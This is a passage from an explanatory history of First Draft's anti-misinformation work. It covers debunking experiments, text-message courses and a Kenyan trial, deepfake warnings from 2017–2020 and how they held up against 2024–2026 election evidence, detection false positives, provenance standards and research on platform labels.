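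In the second experiment, readers who took the quiz remembered more of the article's details a week later, but their belief in the rumour had risen again by as much as other readers' had.

Every participant read an article, so the experiments had no control group to show how much ratings would have changed without one. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to design a debunk than about the exact size of its effect.

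### Courses by text message

First Draft taught the public as well as journalists. In July 2020 it launched a free text-message course to prepare Americans for false claims about that year's election. Owen (2020) reported for Nieman Lab that the two-week course was meant to teach people about the techniques of disinformation and help them discuss it with family and friends. First Draft also offered a five-day version, *Protection from deception*.

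The best test of this kind of teaching was a randomised trial in Kenya, which Athey (2022) registered in *Inoculation against misinformation*. It tested five-day courses that researchers at Stanford University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed with First Draft. The participants were English-speaking adults recruited through Facebook advertisements, who would earn mobile phone credit for finishing the course and the surveys. Before and after the course, they saw posts like those on social media and said whether they would share them.

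The "Emotions" version of the course taught people to stop and think when a post made them feel afraid, angry or superior. The "Tactics" version, later renamed "Reasoning", explained tricks such as misleading graphs and imposter websites. A third version combined the two. One control group received no course until after the second survey, and another received only a daily reminder that misinformation is harmful.

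About 9,000 people took part. In *Emotion- versus Reasoning-Based Drivers of Misinformation Sharing*, Athey, Cersosimo and colleagues found that the courses reduced the sharing of misinformation by 28% on average, compared with no course. The Emotions course worked best, especially on posts that played on people's feelings, and it did no worse than the others on posts that used faulty reasoning. About two months later, 88% of the effect remained.

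This is much stronger evidence than First Draft had for CrossCheck, because the study assigned people to courses at random. The people who learned to pause did better than those who learned to spot the tricks, which is slightly awkward for an organisation that began by teaching verification. The result may not apply to journalists, who have to establish whether a post is true and cannot simply decline to share it.

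The trial measured what people said they would do. Participants had signed up for a course on misinformation and knew which answers were expected. The 28% may also include the effect of hearing about the subject every day, which is why the researchers planned the reminder group. Golub Capital Social Impact Lab's *Slowing the Spread* describes what appears to be the same trial and says the next step is to test whether such courses change behaviour on real social media. The Stanford lab credits the courses to Brown's Information Futures Lab, where First Draft's work was moving when Athey registered the trial.

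### Attempts in other countries

Newsrooms in Britain and Germany were less willing than French ones to work together during their own 2017 elections. Smyrnaios and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The American election had just alarmed French journalists, and the rush to launch CrossCheck gave senior editors little time to say no. The second reason does not fit Britain very well, because Theresa May called the June election only seven weeks in advance. Participants mentioned the rise of Le Pen's Front National and the collapse of the traditional parties, which may have made the danger seem greater in France. CrossCheck did inspire a similar project in Japan within months.

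Comprova, a Brazilian collaboration led by Abraji, the country's association of investigative journalists, has outlived First Draft. Its members work in much the same way, looking for suspicious posts that are spreading widely, investigating them and publishing the results across their network. In July 2024 Comprova began monitoring the campaign for that year's municipal elections with 42 media outlets, according to O Popular (2024), a Brazilian newspaper. Google, which had paid for CrossCheck, hosted the opening meeting at its offices in São Paulo.

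## Warnings about deepfakes and how they held up

In their 2017 report for the Council of Europe, Wardle and Derakhshan also looked ahead to fabricated sound and video. First Draft's *Council of Europe Report* lists their recommendations, which warned technology companies not to concentrate on text because they expected fabricated audio to become a growing problem. They also asked search engines to build "authenticity engines" and watermarking technologies, so that people could find and trust original material as fabrications became more sophisticated. They did not explain how such an engine would work. More modestly, they proposed giving trusted partners more of the metadata that platforms usually strip from images, such as the time and place of capture.

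### The 2018 meeting

On 11 June 2018, First Draft and WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, brought together 30 technologists, researchers and journalists to discuss deepfakes. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. WITNESS's *Summary of Discussions and Next Step Recommendations* (2018) therefore reports the meeting's views without showing which ones First Draft shared. Most participants came from Silicon Valley or elsewhere in the United States.

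Deepfakes then were mostly face swaps. Their makers trained two neural networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones, which improved both. The method needed many good pictures of the target and often failed.

The organisers and participants drew up 27 threat scenarios. In some, a convincing double of a political leader calls for action, or a fake appears just before a vote, when many democracies restrict election coverage. In others, someone slips a few good fakes into a genuine leak to discredit all of it, or floods a newsroom with videos it cannot verify. Poorly funded courts might start rejecting genuine footage because they could no longer distinguish it from fakes.

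The meeting produced eight recommendations, and First Draft undertook to work on three of them.

| Recommendation | Who took it on |
|---|---|
| Research how to track a file's origin and edits without endangering privacy or free speech | WITNESS |
| Model the threats to particular groups, such as journalists and human rights defenders | Nobody named |
| Hold public and private talks on how platforms could coordinate | WITNESS |
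| Build tools that investigators already wanted, above all reverse video search | Platforms and search companies |
| Share detection methods between forensic researchers, journalists and human rights investigators | WITNESS and First Draft |
| Write playbooks for likely scenarios | WITNESS and First Draft |
| Include people from the Global South, lawyers, policymakers and artists | Nobody named |
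| Identify the important research questions and lead research on them | First Draft |

Reverse video search would help journalists find recycled footage as well as deepfakes. The participants wanted it because they saw many synthetic media problems as existing verification problems. The summary also suggested that newsroom coalitions such as CrossCheck should add deepfakes to their planning.

### Wardle's forecasts

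That December, Wardle wrote in Nieman Lab's *Forget deepfakes* that she wasn't worried about deepfakes at all. First Draft had just monitored the Brazilian presidential election and the American midterms, where it mostly found old pictures, images out of context and misleading statistics. She said academics and technologists agreed that the technology was "roughly four years away" from being able to do real harm. She was much more worried about divisive memes passing between friends and relatives in closed groups, where researchers could not see them.

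She was a little more alarmed by 2020, when she chaired a panel at ISOJ, an online journalism conference. According to the transcript, ISOJ's *How to fight deepfake and cheapfake videos* (2020), she still wasn't very worried about deepfakes and was more concerned about people dismissing real events as fake. But she thought "we could actually be in really serious trouble by 2022". She also admitted that the word "deepfake" was useful to her, because people who had ignored manipulated images for a decade now invited her to talk about deepfakes, and she could use the invitation to warn them about cheapfakes.

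### When the harm came

Both of Wardle's estimates pointed to 2022, and they were good forecasts of what the technology would be able to do. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) calls 2023 the year the world "woke up to generative AI". Wardle credited the first estimate to other people, so it is better evidence of what experts thought in 2018 than of special foresight at First Draft.

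It is harder to date when deepfakes began causing serious harm, because the answer depends on who was harmed. The summary of the 2018 meeting mentioned Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whom attackers had targeted with a faked pornographic video. She was seriously harmed before Wardle made either forecast.

Heavy use of AI-generated media in American elections came after 2022. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that campaigns spent only about $50,000 on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 cycle, according to *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The project's own *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 such advertisements by 4 September 2026, costing just under $80 million. In October the count was 220 and the spending more than $137 million.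 After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and reported that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups.

These totals include advertisements that campaigns merely enhanced with AI, so they do not measure deepfakes alone. The project found its examples by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visual signs of AI, and it considers its figures an undercount. Some of the growth may be due to people looking harder, but that could hardly explain a rise from thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions.

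The spending seems to have had little effect. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Republicans lost heavily despite the advertisements. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. His win is weak evidence, since he might have won by more without the deepfakes. Still, nothing in the 2026 results suggests the electoral disaster that people feared in 2018.

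### Deepfakes compared with cheapfakes

The professionals on Wardle's 2020 panel supported her view that cheapfakes mattered more than deepfakes. Rhona Tarrant of Storyful said deepfakes had not yet affected her daily work. Most of the ones she saw came from people warning about deepfakes, or from fans putting Sylvester Stallone's face into *Home Alone*. Her biggest problem was real video with a false description, such as old footage shared as Iranian strikes on American bases. Christina Anagnostopoulos said Reuters had encountered every type of manipulated video covered in its training course except synthetic video, "that we know of". That qualification matters because a perfect deepfake would not appear in a fact-checker's records.

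Evidence from the 2024 elections was broadly similar. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a candidate's words. Kapoor and Narayanan also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, in which cheapfakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content.

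By 2026 the comparison was less one-sided. In one advertisement, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee showed a synthetic Talarico reading out posts the real Talarico had written years earlier. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that the fake Talarico then praised the posts with the words "So true." Before AI, the committee would have needed an actor or a caption, and neither would have looked like a confession. Other advertisements were closer to cartoons, including one that showed a Republican primary candidate for governor of Florida hosting Iranian leaders as they attacked a Star of David with scimitars.

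Wardle was therefore right about the years when she advised newsrooms, and probably right about 2024. The advertising figures show deepfakes have since become a normal campaign tool in the United States. They cannot show whether deepfakes now outnumber cheapfakes, because the Wesleyan count covers only advertisements made with AI. The count also leaves out the private groups that worried Wardle most.

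### Denying real events

Participants at the meeting had warned of two dangers, that people might be unable to prove something was real and that they might pass off a fake as real. The meeting's summary concluded that the first was more worrying, and Wardle agreed in 2020. A politician who can dismiss any genuine recording as a deepfake gains what researchers call the liar's dividend.

An experiment from the same year gives this view some support. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain a synthetic video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some saw only a deceptive extract, and others saw the full version, in which the comedian Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. Across all versions, about 16% of participants believed that Obama had made the remark, while 33% were unsure. About 36% of those who saw an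 extract were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. The video caused more doubt than false belief, although many viewers may have recognized the clip, which was already famous.

Doubting a fake is different from disbelieving something real, which *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested more directly in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. These false denials won back some support when participants had only read about the scandal, but mostly failed when participants had seen it on video.

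This is a problem for the forecast, because deepfakes were supposed to undermine video evidence in particular. But Schiff and colleagues published their results before realistic AI video became routine in campaigns, so participants may have trusted video more than they would today. There is little newer evidence either way. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts fear voters will begin to doubt what is real, but that fear doesn't show that they have. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that election officials also worry about public trust. Denial is a real danger, but Wardle's ranking of it above deception remains unproven.

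### Detection and false alarms

Some researchers at the 2018 meeting were fairly relaxed because they expected detection to keep up. Software was already much better than people at spotting fakes, and developers could retrain it with examples of each new technique. Others disagreed, and the summary acknowledged that detection could lag behind new techniques.

Two years later the optimists' case looked weaker. Matthew Wright, a computer scientist on Wardle's panel, described a contest in which Facebook tested detectors on videos that had not been used to train them. No team scored above 70%. Wright said his own group's detector worked well on a single face looking at the camera, but had trouble with other angles and multiple faces. It was also overconfident, and sometimes became more confident as a video got stranger.

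Detectors were still weak against newer fakes. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024 and tested leading open-source detectors on them. Scores on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake were 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as forensic experts.

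Voters may ask a chatbot whether an image or recording is real. In 2026 the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested how well chatbots could tell. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. They did consistently reject election conspiracy theories. A general chatbot is not a specialised detector, so these results are weak evidence of how well the best available tools work.

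Even a very good detector can mistake many genuine videos for deepfakes. The meeting's summary warned that on a large platform a false positive rate of .001, or one genuine video in every thousand, would be "an extremely serious problem". Suppose people upload 100 million videos a day and one in 10,000 is a deepfake. A detector that catches 95% of the 10,000 fakes would flag 9,500 of them. At that false positive rate, it would also flag about 100,000 genuine videos, so more than nine out of ten flagged videos would be real.

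The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common fakes are. If one video in 100 were fake, the same detector would catch 950,000 fakes a day, and only about one flag in ten would be wrong. But it would still wrongly flag videos from roughly 99,000 uploaders every day. Participants at the meeting were particularly worried that such errors might affect a vulnerable group.

### Proving that a recording is real

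The alternative to detecting fakes is to record where genuine files come from, which is close to what Wardle and Derakhshan asked for in 2017. In the simplest version, a camera signs each recording with a cryptographic key, and any later change to the file either breaks the signature or adds an entry to the record.

Participants in 2018 listed authentication and provenance tools among the "low-hanging fruit". However, the group that discussed provenance in detail concluded that it was harder than the public debate suggested. Anyone can film a fake playing on a screen and produce a new, properly signed recording of it. The system also has to cover every phone from every manufacturer. A record that identifies the person filming could endanger a witness to police violence, and if viewers come to expect such records, they may distrust people who cannot safely provide them. One suggestion was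 a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that could show a file met a standard without revealing who made it.

The industry has since made progress on the technical part. In 2021 Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes an open standard for signed records of this kind. The standard cannot prove that a scene wasn't staged, and a file without a record may still be genuine.

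The law has moved more slowly in the United States. Bode and Groome noted after the midterms that no federal law governed the use of AI in elections, which left states and local officials to make their own rules. The Talarico advertisement was labeled "AI-generated", but in small type in the lower right-hand corner.

### Research on labels

First Draft had studied labels of this sort with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and news organisations. Emily Saltz, who came from The New York Times, led the work as a research fellow. In 2020 the two organisations published twelve principles for platform designers. *It matters how platforms label manipulated media*, by Saltz, Shane and colleagues, recommended that a label be at least as noticeable as the media it describes, emphasise the facts over the falsehood and give users a way to contest it. It also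 warned of the "implied truth effect": when a platform labels some fakes, people may assume that it has checked everything else. The principles drew on hundreds of studies, but the team acknowledged that much of that research was done in artificial settings.

Saltz, Leibowicz and Wardle (2020), in *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms*, interviewed 15 Americans about labels in their own feeds. All 15 used at least one news source with a poor record for accuracy. They looked at several platforms' labels on a doctored photograph of a shark on a flooded highway. Eight thought platforms had a duty to mark false material, while seven found labels judgmental or paternalistic. Facebook had blocked a false picture that one woman shared to teach her friends about fact-checking.

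Another 23 people kept a diary for 11 days. They recorded 121 images and videos that had provoked a strong reaction or carried a label, though only 14 were labeled. At the start, nine participants named photoshopped and deepfake edits among the most harmful tactics. In the diaries, however, the most common problems were real media in a misleading context, which affected nine people, and media that they considered accurate but others had dismissed as false, which affected eight. These results fit Wardle's two main worries rather well, but a sample of 23 can only be suggestive, and some of the media that participants considered accurate may have been false.

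*Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood* describes a larger follow-up survey of 1,207 Americans in March 2021. Of these, 49% had seen a platform act against misinformation since the 2020 election. About 40% believed that platforms checked most or all posts, a belief that would make an unlabelled fake look true. Democrats supported such measures much more than Republicans did, but in both parties people who had seen labels they thought were wrong were less supportive. The survey cannot show that seeing these labels caused the opposition. If it did, people would soon stop trusting the labels of a detector that wrongly flagged 100,000 videos a day.

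None of this research measured whether labels changed what people believed, but First Draft was studying how the public responds, as it had promised at the 2018 meeting.

### Harms that received less attention

The 2018 scenarios included attacks on women, but only as a way of discrediting journalists and human rights defenders. The list left out sexual deepfakes of people with no public role, although the summary mentioned elsewhere that some sites had banned deepfakes and that people had proposed changing the law on sexual images. Leibowicz and Cardona wrote in 2024 about sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift. A sexual deepfake can humiliate its target even if every viewer knows it is fake, so verification and labels do little to help.

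Fraud received even less attention. Participants at the meeting recognised that personalised fake voices were a new threat, and one scenario was "laser phishing", the mass production of visual content tailored to individuals. But no scenario involved a criminal cloning a relative's or manager's voice to ask for money. By 2024, Leibowicz and Cardona could cite a deepfake scam that cost $25 million. Wardle and Derakhshan were right in 2017 to expect trouble from fabricated audio, but they were thinking about public information rather than scams that need to convince only one person.

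The warnings also underestimated text. Participants at the 2018 meeting complained that journalists and platforms concentrated too much on written falsehoods. Ahmed describes a later operation that needed no video, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world before OpenAI stopped them in 2026.

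The scenarios also assumed that people who made political deepfakes would want to hide it. None of the 27 described a major party paying to broadcast one under its own name, with a label in the corner.
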